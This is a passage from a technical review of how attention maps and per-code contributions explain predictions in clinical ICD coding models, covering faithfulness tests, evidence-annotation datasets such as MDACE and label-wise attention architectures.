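$$\frac{\alpha_n}{1-\alpha_n}\left(\bar z_\ell - \beta_\ell^\top h_n\right),$$

where $\bar z_\ell$ is the logit without its offset. Deleting "furosemide" raises the diabetes logit by about 0.96, far more than its contribution of −0.175 suggests. Deleting "creatinine" also raises it, by about 0.09, even though its contribution is positive. Its support of 1.0 is below the average of 1.275, so the attention it occupies would do more good elsewhere. The contribution is the token's share of the existing total, while deletion compares that total with a different one. An interface that displays either number should make clear which it is.

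### RETAIN and contributions to each diagnosis

This kind of decomposition is older than the dispute about attention. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a model that predicts diagnoses from a patient's earlier visits, each recorded as a list of diagnosis, medication and procedure codes. It computes one weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit $j$ and a second set of weights, here written as a vector $\gamma_j$, that scales each coordinate of the visit's vector. If $e_k$ is the vector for medical item $k$, and $x_{j,k}$ is 1 when the item appears in visit $j$ and 0 otherwise, the item's contribution to diagnosis $\ell$ is

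$$\omega_\ell(j,k) = \alpha_j\, \beta_\ell^\top (\gamma_j \odot e_k)\, x_{j,k} ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Both sets of attention weights are the same for all diagnoses predicted at a given time. Only $\beta_\ell$ changes. In one of their experiments, Choi and colleagues predicted 283 groups of diagnoses in this way. They explain that $\alpha$ alone identifies an influential visit "but not why" it was influential.

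The main test was predicting heart failure in primary care patients. RETAIN reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.8705, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent neural network (a network that processes a sequence step by step), so the decomposition reduced accuracy very little. In one patient's record, old skin problems contributed little to the prediction, while recent heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat contributed a lot. Adding two drugs for the irregular heartbeat produced negative contributions and lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 21.7%. An attention heatmap could not have shown that reduction. But the negative contributions only describe what the model computed, and don't establish that the drugs protected this patient.

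When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits in the same record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. Each visit's vector depends only on the items recorded in it, so reversing the order left the vectors unchanged, and the whole drop came from changes in the attention weights. The contribution formula divides up a given prediction exactly, but it treats those weights as fixed, so it leaves out how one event changes the attention that the others receive.

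### Why a contribution belongs to a position, not a word

RETAIN has an advantage over text models because its vector for each medical item contains no information from other items. In a coding model, the vector $h_n$ at "creatinine" also reflects the surrounding text. If the note says "diabetic nephropathy, creatinine 2.4", some of the support for diabetes at that position may come from the word "diabetic". The formula still gives "creatinine" a contribution of +0.25 and cannot divide it between the two words. In a transformer, the information in $h_n$ could have come from anywhere in the same segment.

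Experiments suggest that this mixing matters a great deal. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two word orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For distinguishing acute from chronic anaemia in MIMIC-III discharge summaries, the average correlation was about 0.42 with a recurrent encoder, which spreads information along the whole text, and 0.81 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. For recognising diabetes, it was 0.38 to 0.47 with the recurrent encoder, depending on the predicted class, and 0.68 with the simple one.

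Training can also strengthen the link between a word and its vector. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe work by Tutek and Šnajder, who trained models to keep each token's encoded vector closer to the vector of the original word, and the attention weights became more faithful. Giving every diagnosis its own attention weights does not strengthen this link, because those weights still apply to vectors that contain information from surrounding words.

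### The dispute over attention as explanation

The anaemia and diabetes models also show that attention weights can fail to explain a prediction even without any sharing between diagnoses. Each model made a single decision, so no other code could have affected its attention weights. Jain and Wallace argued that a faithful attention map should agree with other measures of importance, and that a very different map should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither held consistently.

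Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention maps change the prediction. They first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely moved, even when the original model had put much of its attention on one word. They then searched for the most different set of weights that would change the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found one that put the attention on entirely different words. Notes that the model classified as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the prediction considerably, and substitute weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify diabetes so reliably that the model has to attend to them.

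In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, published a few months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for every text while leaving the rest of the network alone. No trained model had produced those weights, so their existence is weak evidence about models people would use. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only possible one, writing that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

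Their own experiments used the same hospital notes. Forcing the model to give every token equal weight reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, so the learned weights improved the predictions. For classifying news articles, the reduction was only 0.004, and learned attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions when it performs almost as well without them.

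They also gave the recurrent model's learned attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contained information about which words matter for diabetes.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. For diabetes, one such model matched the original F1 of 0.775, although its attention differed from the original by 0.41 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Two working models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different highlights, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence about the model behind it. Both maps may still be faithful, since the two models may use different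 evidence. When the simple network was given weights from a more extreme model of this kind, its F1 was only 0.503, so the alternative weights were a less useful guide to the words.

Much of the later work added to the case against raw weights. According to Bibal and colleagues, Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the highest attention changed the model's decision less often than removing the words with the highest gradient-based scores. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) used human studies to test whether attention maps help people understand a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

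Some researchers tried to correct the attention weights instead. Kobayashi and colleagues took into account the size of the vector that each weight multiplies, since a large weight on a tiny vector adds little. That corrects one fault, but the vector's size is the same for every code, so a shared head would still produce one map for all diagnoses. Sun and Lu came closer to the contributions in the worked example. Bibal and colleagues report that Sun and Lu gave each token one score for the attention it attracts and another for the class it favours, and used both to explain why predictions can stay stable when attention changes.

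These findings suggest that raw attention weights in a clinical coding model have two separate faults. They can misrepresent even a single decision, because they ignore the final layer and because the vectors they weight already contain context from the surrounding text. A shared head's weights are also the same for every diagnosis. Calculating contributions for each code accounts for the final layer and makes the explanation specific to that code, but the vectors still contain context from the surrounding text.

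### When the same words should appear for two diagnoses

Even a map that changes with the code should sometimes highlight the same words for different codes. This overlap is proper if a word raised the scores of both codes and is medical evidence for both. It is harmful blur if a word appears in the explanation of one code only because the head attends to it for another. In the worked example, "furosemide" in the explanation of diabetes is a clear case of blur.

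Creatinine is harder to classify because the answer depends on the exact code. In a patient with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, a high creatinine value supports the code for kidney disease and E11.22 (type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease), but it counts against E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications).

Similarly, six of the 25 ICD-9 codes that Choi and colleagues used to identify heart failure describe heart and kidney disease together. Two of these, 404.91 and 404.93, differ only in the stage of the kidney disease. Hiding creatinine from all cardiac explanations to make them look specific would remove evidence needed for these codes.

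Codes from the same family raise a different difficulty. The list also contains 15 codes under 428, including acute systolic heart failure (428.21) and chronic systolic heart failure (428.22). "Heart failure" and "systolic" are proper evidence for both, but a coder choosing between them needs to know what separates them. Subtracting one logit from the other answers that question:

$$z_a - z_b = \sum_n \alpha_n\, (\beta_a - \beta_b)^\top h_n + b_a - b_b .$$

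Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shared head gives "heart failure" a weight of 0.6, "systolic" 0.3 and "acute" 0.1. "Heart failure" has a support of 3.0 for both the acute code, 428.21, and the chronic one, and "systolic" has a support of 2.0 for both. "Acute" has a support of 2.5 for the acute code and −2.5 for the chronic one. The contributions of the first two terms cancel when the codes are compared, so "acute" accounts for the entire difference of 0.5 between the logits, apart from any difference in offsets. Yet "acute" is the faintest term on the attention map. It also makes the smallest contribution to 428.21 when weight is multiplied by support, at 0.25 against 1.8 for "heart failure" and 0.6 for "systolic". A highlight can therefore be correct for a diagnosis without explaining why the model preferred that diagnosis to a closely related one.

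Sometimes a model predicts a code mainly because another diagnosis usually accompanies it. For example, "cardiomyopathy" can raise the score for kidney disease in a note with no evidence about the kidneys. Highlighting "cardiomyopathy" would then be faithful, because the model did rely on it, but a coder could not use it to justify the kidney code. Hiding the word would make the explanation look better, but it would also hide the reason to reject the prediction.

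A shared attention map can also hide why the model predicted a particular code. Suppose the model predicts kidney disease from a note that mentions cardiomyopathy and reports a normal creatinine value, and the head attends to "creatinine" because it helps score another code. A reviewer who sees "creatinine" highlighted next to "cardiomyopathy" may conclude that a laboratory result supported the kidney prediction. Each word's contribution to the kidney code would show that nearly all of the score came from "cardiomyopathy".

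## How to test an explanation of one diagnosis

In the worked example, anyone can check how much "insulin" or "furosemide" contributed to each diagnosis, because the model is small enough to compute by hand. A real coding model mixes information between words before it scores a code, so researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the note, running the model again and seeing which scores change. To measure plausibility, they compare the highlights with passages that human coders marked. A model with thousands of outputs also needs a test of code-specificity, which is the extent to which the highlighted words affect the explained code rather than other codes.

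### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, set out the two usual measures of faithfulness. Let $\hat{y}_\ell(x)$ be the probability of code $\ell$ for note $x$, and let $r_\ell$ be the words highlighted for that code. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_\ell = \hat{y}_\ell(x) - \hat{y}_\ell(x \setminus r_\ell), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_\ell = \hat{y}_\ell(x) - \hat{y}_\ell(r_\ell) .$$

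Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability of the diagnosis falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a low value is good.

The model with one shared head and three informative words gives diabetes a probability of 0.78 if its offset is zero. The table shows both measures for explanations that highlight a single word. We assume that removing words doesn't change the vectors of the remaining words, and that the remaining attention weights increase so that they again sum to 1.

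| Word highlighted for diabetes | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.17 |
| furosemide | 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| creatinine | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

"Insulin" does well on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the rest of the note counts against diabetes, so the model is more confident in the diagnosis when it sees only "insulin" than when it sees the whole note. "Furosemide" does badly on both. "Creatinine" shows why one measure is not enough. The model is almost as confident in diabetes when it sees only "creatinine" as when it sees the whole note, but removing the word changes little because "insulin" is still there.

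Most attribution methods score every word, so the tester also has to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). These steps are too large for discharge summaries, where the evidence for a code is often a single two-token phrase. In a 1,500-word summary, the smallest step removes 15 words and the largest removes 750. They also describe a simpler option, removing about as many words as human annotators usually mark, which suits coding better.

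DeYoung and colleagues compare each result with a random ordering of the words, and the only medical dataset among their seven shows why. The model had to decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. Attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with the evidence humans had marked, where 1 is perfect, and a gradient-based method scored 0.016. But the comprehensiveness of the attention weights was −0.002, no better than the −0.001 of a random ordering, while the gradient method reached 0.046. The attention weights were therefore plausible to a human reader but, by this test, unfaithful to the model. The model was also poor at the task, with an F1 of 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that weak models tend to show only marginal differences on these measures.

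### Problems with deletion

A discharge summary with words deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and one reduced to a single drug name is even less like it. The score may therefore fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main criticisms of deletion tests. Its experiments replace words with a mask token, a placeholder that many transformers see during pretraining, which at least preserves the length of the text. Retraining the model on altered notes would reduce the mismatch further, but the retrained model would no longer be the one whose prediction needs explaining.

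Another criticism is that a deletion test is nearly an attribution method itself, so it may favour explanations produced in a similar way. LIME, which also deletes words, had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets DeYoung and colleagues tested.

Testing an explanation by deleting words is harder when a clinical note repeats them. Beckh and colleagues examined a model's highlights in one note that had "hypertension" in four places. If the model needs only one mention, deleting any one of them barely changes the score, even though the word is the whole reason for the prediction. The test has to remove all the mentions together.

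Deletion scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each take four words as input and give a total score of 1. One assigns the words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other assigns them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Since the models are linear, these numbers are the words' true contributions. Removing the words in order of importance lowers the first model's score by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's score falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer words.

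The effect is large in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the best attainable comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly ideal for the first and poor for the second. A coding model with separate attention for each code could therefore score higher on comprehensiveness than one with a shared head simply because each of its predictions depends on fewer words.

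Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could achieve:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The time grows with the square of the length, so a 1,500-token note would take nearly an hour and a half, and each code would need its own search. The correction often changed the ranking of models but rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Comparing methods on the same coding model is therefore much safer than comparing one model with another.

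### Which codes move

Comprehensiveness concerns only the explained code. To test code-specificity, one can record what the same deletion does to every other code:

$$E_{\ell j} = \hat{y}_j(x) - \hat{y}_j(x \setminus r_\ell) .$$

These numbers form a table with a row for each explained code $\ell$ and a column for each affected code $j$. The diagonal entries are the comprehensiveness scores. If an explanation is code-specific, removing the words highlighted for $\ell$ changes the score for $\ell$ but has little effect on other codes, except those that properly share the evidence. Computing the table takes fairly little compute, because one run of the model on the shortened note fills a whole row.

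The table below shows the worked example's results for two kinds of explanation, each highlighting its top word. Positive numbers mean the probability fell, and negative numbers mean it rose.

| Explanation | Explained code | Word removed | Fall in diabetes | Fall in heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attention weights | Diabetes | insulin | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Shared attention weights | Heart failure | insulin | 0.25 | −0.15 |
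| Contributions to each code | Diabetes | insulin | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Contributions to each code | Heart failure | furosemide | −0.12 | 0.25 |

The rows for the shared attention map are identical, and its explanation of heart failure fails the test because the probability rises. With contributions, the probability falls clearly on the diagonal for both codes.

The other entries are not zero even for the contributions, because removing "insulin" shifts attention to "furosemide", which raises the score for heart failure. When codes share a head, deleting a word can therefore change the scores for other codes even if the explanation is right. This is another reason why comparing explanations of one model is safer than comparing models.

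The closest published measure is a ratio from Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*. If $c$ is the code with the highest probability and $\tilde{x}$ is the input after the removal, then

$$R = \frac{\hat{y}_c(x) - \hat{y}_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_{j \neq c} \left| \hat{y}_j(x) - \hat{y}_j(\tilde{x}) \right|} .$$

The formula's numerator is the fall in the leading code, and the denominator is the total change in all the other codes, counting both increases and decreases. The paper's main experiments remove one component of a token's vector rather than the whole token, but the formula works for either. In the paper's example, removing a "depression" component should lower the codes for depressive disorders and leave the code for postoperative wound infection almost unchanged.

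The ratio condenses the table into one number and loses much of its information. Diabetes is the leading code in the worked example, and both explanations highlight "insulin" for it, so both get a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio never tests the explanation of heart failure, where the shared map goes wrong. It also ignores the size of the effect. A fall of 0.001 with a total change of 0.002 elsewhere gives 0.5, which is better than the highest value Wu and colleagues report. Their value of 0.326 comes from a fall of 0.837 and a total change of 2.568. The denominator also grows with the number of codes, since an average change of 0.0003 across 8,000 codes adds up to 2.4.

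The ratio also penalises evidence that codes properly share. In a patient whose cancer has spread to the brain and the bones, removing "metastatic" should lower the scores for both codes. The full table would show which codes' scores changed, so that a coder could judge whether those codes belong together.

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to clinical coding in a way that hides these differences. It measures the change in precision at 8, the share of the model's eight highest-scoring codes that are correct. Precision at 8 covers the whole list of codes, so a map could score well by highlighting words that matter to many diagnoses, even if it could not explain any one of them.

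### Comparing highlights with a coder's marks

Plausibility tests need an evidence span for each code, meaning a stretch of text that a human coder marked as justifying the code. Hardly any public data of this kind existed for clinical coding before *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), for which professional coders marked these spans in part of MIMIC-III.

They score highlights by precision, recall and F1, and the scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose the coder marked "peptic ulcer disease" and the model highlighted only "peptic", as one of their models did. Matching individual tokens gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. Matching whole spans gives zero for all three. DeYoung and colleagues use an intermediate rule that accepts a highlighted span if the tokens it shares with the marked span make up more than half of all the tokens in the two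 spans combined, counting shared tokens once. "Peptic" also fails this test because the spans share only one of three tokens.

An exact comparison also requires positions to match, so it counts an error if the coder marked "hypertension" near the top of the note and the model highlighted it in the discharge diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues therefore add scores that compare only the strings, wherever they occur. These scores can be too high, because a string like "hr" may stand for heart rate in one line and hour in another.

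Beckh and colleagues proposed categories that are closer to what a reviewer needs. An exact match has the same tokens as the human evidence. A proximate match overlaps every marked passage and has no tokens more than ten tokens away from the marked passages, so it at least leads the coder to the right place. The remaining categories are partial match, no match and empty.

### MDACE and its two kinds of annotation

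MDACE has two parts because American hospitals bill in two ways. Two coders annotated 302 hospital stays as inpatient cases, and two others annotated 52 of them for professional fees ("Profee"), the separate charges for doctors' services. Some papers therefore count 302 cases and others 354. The inpatient coders marked sufficient evidence, enough to justify each code, as they would at work. The Profee coders had to mark complete evidence, every passage that supports each code. The inpatient part has about 13 spans for 11 codes per stay, and the Profee part has about 107 for 31.

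Sufficient annotation makes recall and precision hard to interpret. If the coder marked one mention of a disease and ignored three others, a model that highlights all four gets a precision of 25% even though every highlight is good evidence. The complete annotation is fairer, but it covers only 52 cases, and Cheng and colleagues concede that its coders may also have missed some passages.

The coders often disagreed before they discussed their work. On three trial charts, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the Profee team. After review, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Some of the early disagreement came from coders marking the same evidence in different places, and some from codes that are optional for billing. The final marks also have gaps. In one case, a coder had highlighted only "effusions" where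 the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". A model that found the full phrase would lose precision even though its answer was more complete.

Beckh and colleagues tested whether the sufficient evidence is part of the complete evidence, as the definitions imply. The two teams agreed on 331 codes in the 118 notes they shared. The inpatient evidence was a subset of the Profee evidence for only 55 of those codes, though the paper describes a test for strict subsets, which may have excluded codes with identical marks. So a passage that one professional considered enough to justify a code was often missing from another's supposedly complete list.

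They also found that inpatient evidence in discharge summaries tends to lie near the beginning and the end, so a model that cuts off long notes can lose much of it. Sufficient evidence did not come earlier than complete evidence, although they had expected it to because people read from the top.

For most codes, the marked text shared almost no words with the code's official title. The wording varied much more for some codes than for others. Hypertension (I10) had 133 spans but only eight different strings, while history of nicotine dependence (Z87.891) had 20 spans and 19 different strings. One of those was "in the distant past", which supports the code only when read with the earlier words about smoking. A model that highlighted "smoked" in that sentence would score zero against this span.

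### RD-IV-10 and the choice of codes

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* makes two main objections to MDACE and offers a new dataset in response. The first is that the marking is sparse, which follows from the instruction to the inpatient coders. The second is that the codes differ from the original MIMIC-III codes. The MDACE coders coded each stay afresh in ICD-10, and software then translated the results into ICD-9. On average, only 37% of a document's codes overlapped with the original ones, and only 14.59% did when the comparison was limited to the 50 most common codes. For the same hospital stays, PLM-ICD had a precision at 8 of 78% against the original codes and 55% against the MDACE codes.

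Cheng and colleagues had reported a similar problem, with the inpatient coders confirming 45% of the original codes. They point out that more than a third of the stays had no operative note, which the coders needed to assign procedure codes, and that coding rules had changed since the original work. The low overlap therefore does not show that the MDACE codes are wrong, but it does mean that a model trained on the original codes is tested on explanations for many codes that it learned to assign by different rules.

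The new dataset, RD-IV-10, has 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. It avoids the shift because annotators were given the hospital's codes and asked to highlight all the text that supports them.

| | MDACE, both parts | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 354 | 150 |
| Codes per summary | 11.57 | 14.82 |
| Evidence spans per summary | 14.10 | 35.94 |
| Tokens per span | 2.13 | 5.44 |
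| Average overlap with the hospital's codes | 37% | 93% |

The overlap is as high as 93% largely because the annotators started from the hospital's list instead of coding the notes themselves. Even so, they found no support in the text for about 8% of the assigned codes, and the code for a history of nicotine dependence was a frequent example.

Richer marking is not necessarily more reliable. One annotator with a medical degree marked all 150 summaries, and a second checked some of the codes in 13 of them. They agreed with an F1 of 53 on tokens and 32 on whole spans. We can hardly expect a model to match the first annotator more closely than another medically trained person did.

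The broader instruction also resulted in the marking of text that supports a different code. In the published examples for Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants, the marked evidence includes "Plavix" and "aspirin". These are antiplatelet drugs, and *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* presents them elsewhere as evidence for Z79.02. A model that highlighted Plavix for Z79.01 would get credit for plausibility even though it gave a coder the wrong reason.

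### Wrong highlights that belong to another diagnosis

Overlap scores penalize all false highlights equally. For code 311 (depressive disorder), the models that Beckh and colleagues examined highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". These models and the attribution method came from *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024). If the coder marked only "depression", highlighting "anxiety" lowers precision exactly as much as highlighting "daily" would. But "daily" is noise, while "anxiety" may be evidence for another diagnosis that often accompanies depression. Highlighting evidence for another diagnosis is the error one would expect from mixing between codes.

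MDACE makes it possible to tell these errors apart because it has evidence spans for every code that its coders assigned to a note. One could sort each code's false highlights into those inside another code's evidence and those outside all evidence. The Profee part would suit this better than the inpatient part, where an unmarked word may be a repeat that the coder skipped. Even in the Profee part, a word inside another code's span could be evidence for both codes, and a deletion test would still be needed to show whether the model used it for the explained code.

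Many highlights that miss the marked span are still correct. Beckh and colleagues read the cases with no match and judged that about half of the highlighted strings meant the same as the human evidence, often because the model had highlighted another mention of it. This share is approximate because they compared the strings out of context and had only basic medical knowledge.

The usual evaluation also covers the wrong set of codes for a reviewer. Beckh and colleagues, following earlier work, scored explanations for every code in the human annotation, whether or not the model predicted it. One model predicted the code in only 374 of the 586 test cases, so more than a third of the explanations were for codes that a coder using the tool would never have seen. Codes that the model predicted wrongly had no human evidence to compare with, and the evaluation left them out. Reviewers most need faithful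 explanations for these wrong predictions, because an explanation could show that the model was relying on evidence for something else.

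## Giving each diagnosis its own attention weights

Label-wise attention is the most common way to avoid producing the same attention map for every diagnosis. Each code has its own query and therefore its own attention weights, so the highlights for heart failure differ from those for diabetes. But all codes still use the same token vectors, and several recent designs let the queries influence one another again.

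### One query for each code

CAML has the simplest version. From the shared token vectors $h_n$, Mullenbach and colleagues compute for each code $\ell$

$$\alpha_{\ell n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell^\top h_n)}{\sum_{m} \exp(u_\ell^\top h_m)}, \qquad v_\ell = \sum_{n} \alpha_{\ell n} h_n, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + b_\ell) .$$

Unlike in a model with one shared head, each diagnosis $\ell$ now has its own query $u_\ell$, weights $\alpha_{\ell n}$ and summary $v_\ell$. The diagnoses still share the token vectors $h_n$, which the model uses both as keys to compare with the query and as values to average.

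Suppose each word in the note with "insulin", "furosemide" and "creatinine" supports each diagnosis as strongly as before, but each diagnosis has its own query. The diabetes query gives the three words scores of 3, 0 and 1, and the heart failure query gives them 0, 3 and 1.

| Token | Shared weight | Weight for diabetes | Contribution to diabetes | Weight for heart failure | Contribution to heart failure |
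|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.40 | 0.84 | +2.53 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| furosemide | 0.35 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.84 | +2.53 |
| creatinine | 0.25 | 0.11 | +0.11 | 0.11 | +0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | +2.62 | 1.00 | +2.57 |

The most prominent word is now the right one for each diagnosis. The predictions also become more confident, because the evidence for one diagnosis no longer has to share attention with the evidence for the other. With offsets of zero, the probability of diabetes rises from 0.78 to 0.93 and that of heart failure from 0.73 to 0.93.

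Separate weights still don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. With one query per code, the gradient on a token's attention score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\ell n}} = \alpha_{\ell n}\, (\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell)\, \beta_\ell^\top (h_n - v_\ell) .$$

If the patient does not have the diagnosis, the error $\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell$ is positive, and training increases attention to tokens that support the code less than the average token does. A query for pneumonia can learn to attend to "lungs clear" because that phrase lowers the score. On a map of the weights, the phrase would look like evidence for pneumonia. Multiplying each weight by $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ corrects this, as it does for a shared head.

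### What LAAT and PLM-ICD still share

LAAT, the model from *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, transforms the token vectors before it compares them with the queries. If the vectors $h_n$ are the columns of a matrix $H$ and the queries are the rows of a matrix $U$, then

$$Z = \tanh(WH), \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(UZ), \qquad V = HA^\top .$$

The softmax normalizes each row, so row $\ell$ of $A$ holds the attention weights for code $\ell$, and column $\ell$ of $V$ is the summary of the note for that code. All codes share the matrix $W$, which is trained on the errors from all of them. The keys are now the columns of $Z$, while the values are still the original vectors in $H$.

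This extra shared step seems to help, though how much depends on the encoder. When Vu and colleagues put CAML's simpler attention into LAAT, validation micro-F1 fell from 58.1 to 43.8. Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022) report that the same swap in PLM-ICD lowered the test score only from 59.8 to 58.1.

PLM-ICD keeps LAAT's attention formulas and changes the encoder. It splits the note into segments of 128 tokens and runs each separately through a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text. It then joins the token vectors end to end, up to 3,072 tokens, and each code's softmax covers all of them.

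| | CAML | LAAT | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | Convolution | Recurrent network, reading in both directions | Pretrained transformer |
| Text that can affect one token's vector | Ten-word window | Whole note | 128-token segment |
| Shared keys | $h_n$ | $\tanh(Wh_n)$ | $\tanh(Wh_n)$ |
| Shared values | $h_n$ | $h_n$ | $h_n$ |
| Separate for each code | Query, output weights | Query, output weights | Query, output weights |

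The second row limits how precisely a map can locate the evidence. Vu and colleagues give the example of V10.46 (personal history of prostate cancer), which depends on the heading "past medical history" and on "prostate cancer" much further down. LAAT's encoder can carry information from the heading to the vector at "prostate cancer". The query for V10.46 could then put all its weight on "prostate cancer", and its map would look the same as one for current prostate cancer.

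Encoding shorter stretches of text would keep each vector closer to its own word but would reduce accuracy somewhat. When Huang and colleagues cut PLM-ICD's segments from 128 tokens to 32, micro-F1 on the development set fell from 59.6 to 57.8 and macro-F1 from 9.2 to 6.9.

### HA-GRU, a model with half-separate weights

Clinical coding models adopted separate attention weights for each code in stages. *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes* (Baumel, Nassour-Kassis and colleagues, 2017) introduced HA-GRU, a recurrent model with two levels of attention. The lower level averages the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, using the same word weights for all codes. The upper level gives each code its own weights over the sentences. An explanation can therefore highlight different sentences for different codes, but within a given sentence it always highlights the same words.

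In one example, the model attended most to a sentence about congestive heart failure when scoring the heart failure code. Within that sentence, "failure" had the highest weight for every code, but that word alone doesn't distinguish heart failure from kidney or respiratory failure.

Separate weights can still highlight the same text for different codes. In another example, a note mentioned cellulitis, a skin infection, of the right leg. The cellulitis code gave most of its attention to that sentence, but the model did not predict it. From the same sentence the model wrongly predicted diabetes and chronic ischaemic heart disease, so a coder checking the heart disease prediction would be shown a sentence about a leg infection. Baumel and colleagues find these errors understandable because the two predicted codes are more frequent and cellulitis often accompanies other conditions in intensive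 care.

### CAML's physician study

CAML dropped the sentence level in 2018 and gave each code its own weights over every position in the note. To find out whether its highlights made medical sense, Mullenbach and colleagues randomly sampled 100 predicted codes from the full MIMIC-III test set. For each code, each of four methods selected its most important four-word passage, shown with five words of context on either side. A physician saw the code, its description and the passages, but not the names of the methods, and selected every passage that adequately explained the code. He could also mark passages as highly informative.

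| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network with max-pooling | 36 | 13 |

The description method uses no trained classifier. It picks the passage whose words best match the code's official title. The researchers left out cases where no passage shared a word with the title, about 12% of the pairs of note and code in the test set, which gave the method an advantage. The physician found its passages about as informative as CAML's, but a passage chosen without looking at the model can't be a faithful account of what the model did. The result is still a warning that informativeness ratings in this kind of study don't show whether an explanation is faithful.

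The max-pooling network is the more relevant comparison for shared heads, since all codes use the same summary of largest values. Yet its explanations differed between codes, because the researchers scored position $i$ for code $\ell$ by

$$\alpha_{i\ell} = \sum_{j:\, a_j = i} \beta_{\ell j} ,$$

where $a_j$ is the position that supplied coordinate $j$. This adds up the code's own output weights for everything the summary took from that position. It is close to a contribution, although it ignores how large each coordinate was.

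CAML got better ratings than this network, but some of the difference may come from CAML being a much better classifier, with a micro-F1 of 0.539 against 0.419. None of the four methods used a shared attention map, and the study had only one physician, so it can't show how much separate weights improved the highlights.

### HLAN beside a fully shared map

*Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2021) later compared shared and separate attention weights directly. Its new model, HLAN, gives each code its own weights at both the word level and the sentence level. Of the two models it was compared with, HAN shares both sets of weights across all codes, and HA-GRU shares only the word weights. The three models otherwise have the same structure, so this is the closest thing in the coding literature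 to a controlled comparison.

They showed each model's highlights for one randomly chosen discharge summary, from a patient with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart failure. The models treated every 25 words as a "sentence". In the table, the number after each sentence is its weight, and the number after each word is the word's weight within that sentence. "Chf" stands for congestive heart failure, and coumadin is a blood thinner.

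| Model | Highlights for atrial fibrillation | Highlights for heart failure |
|---|---|---|
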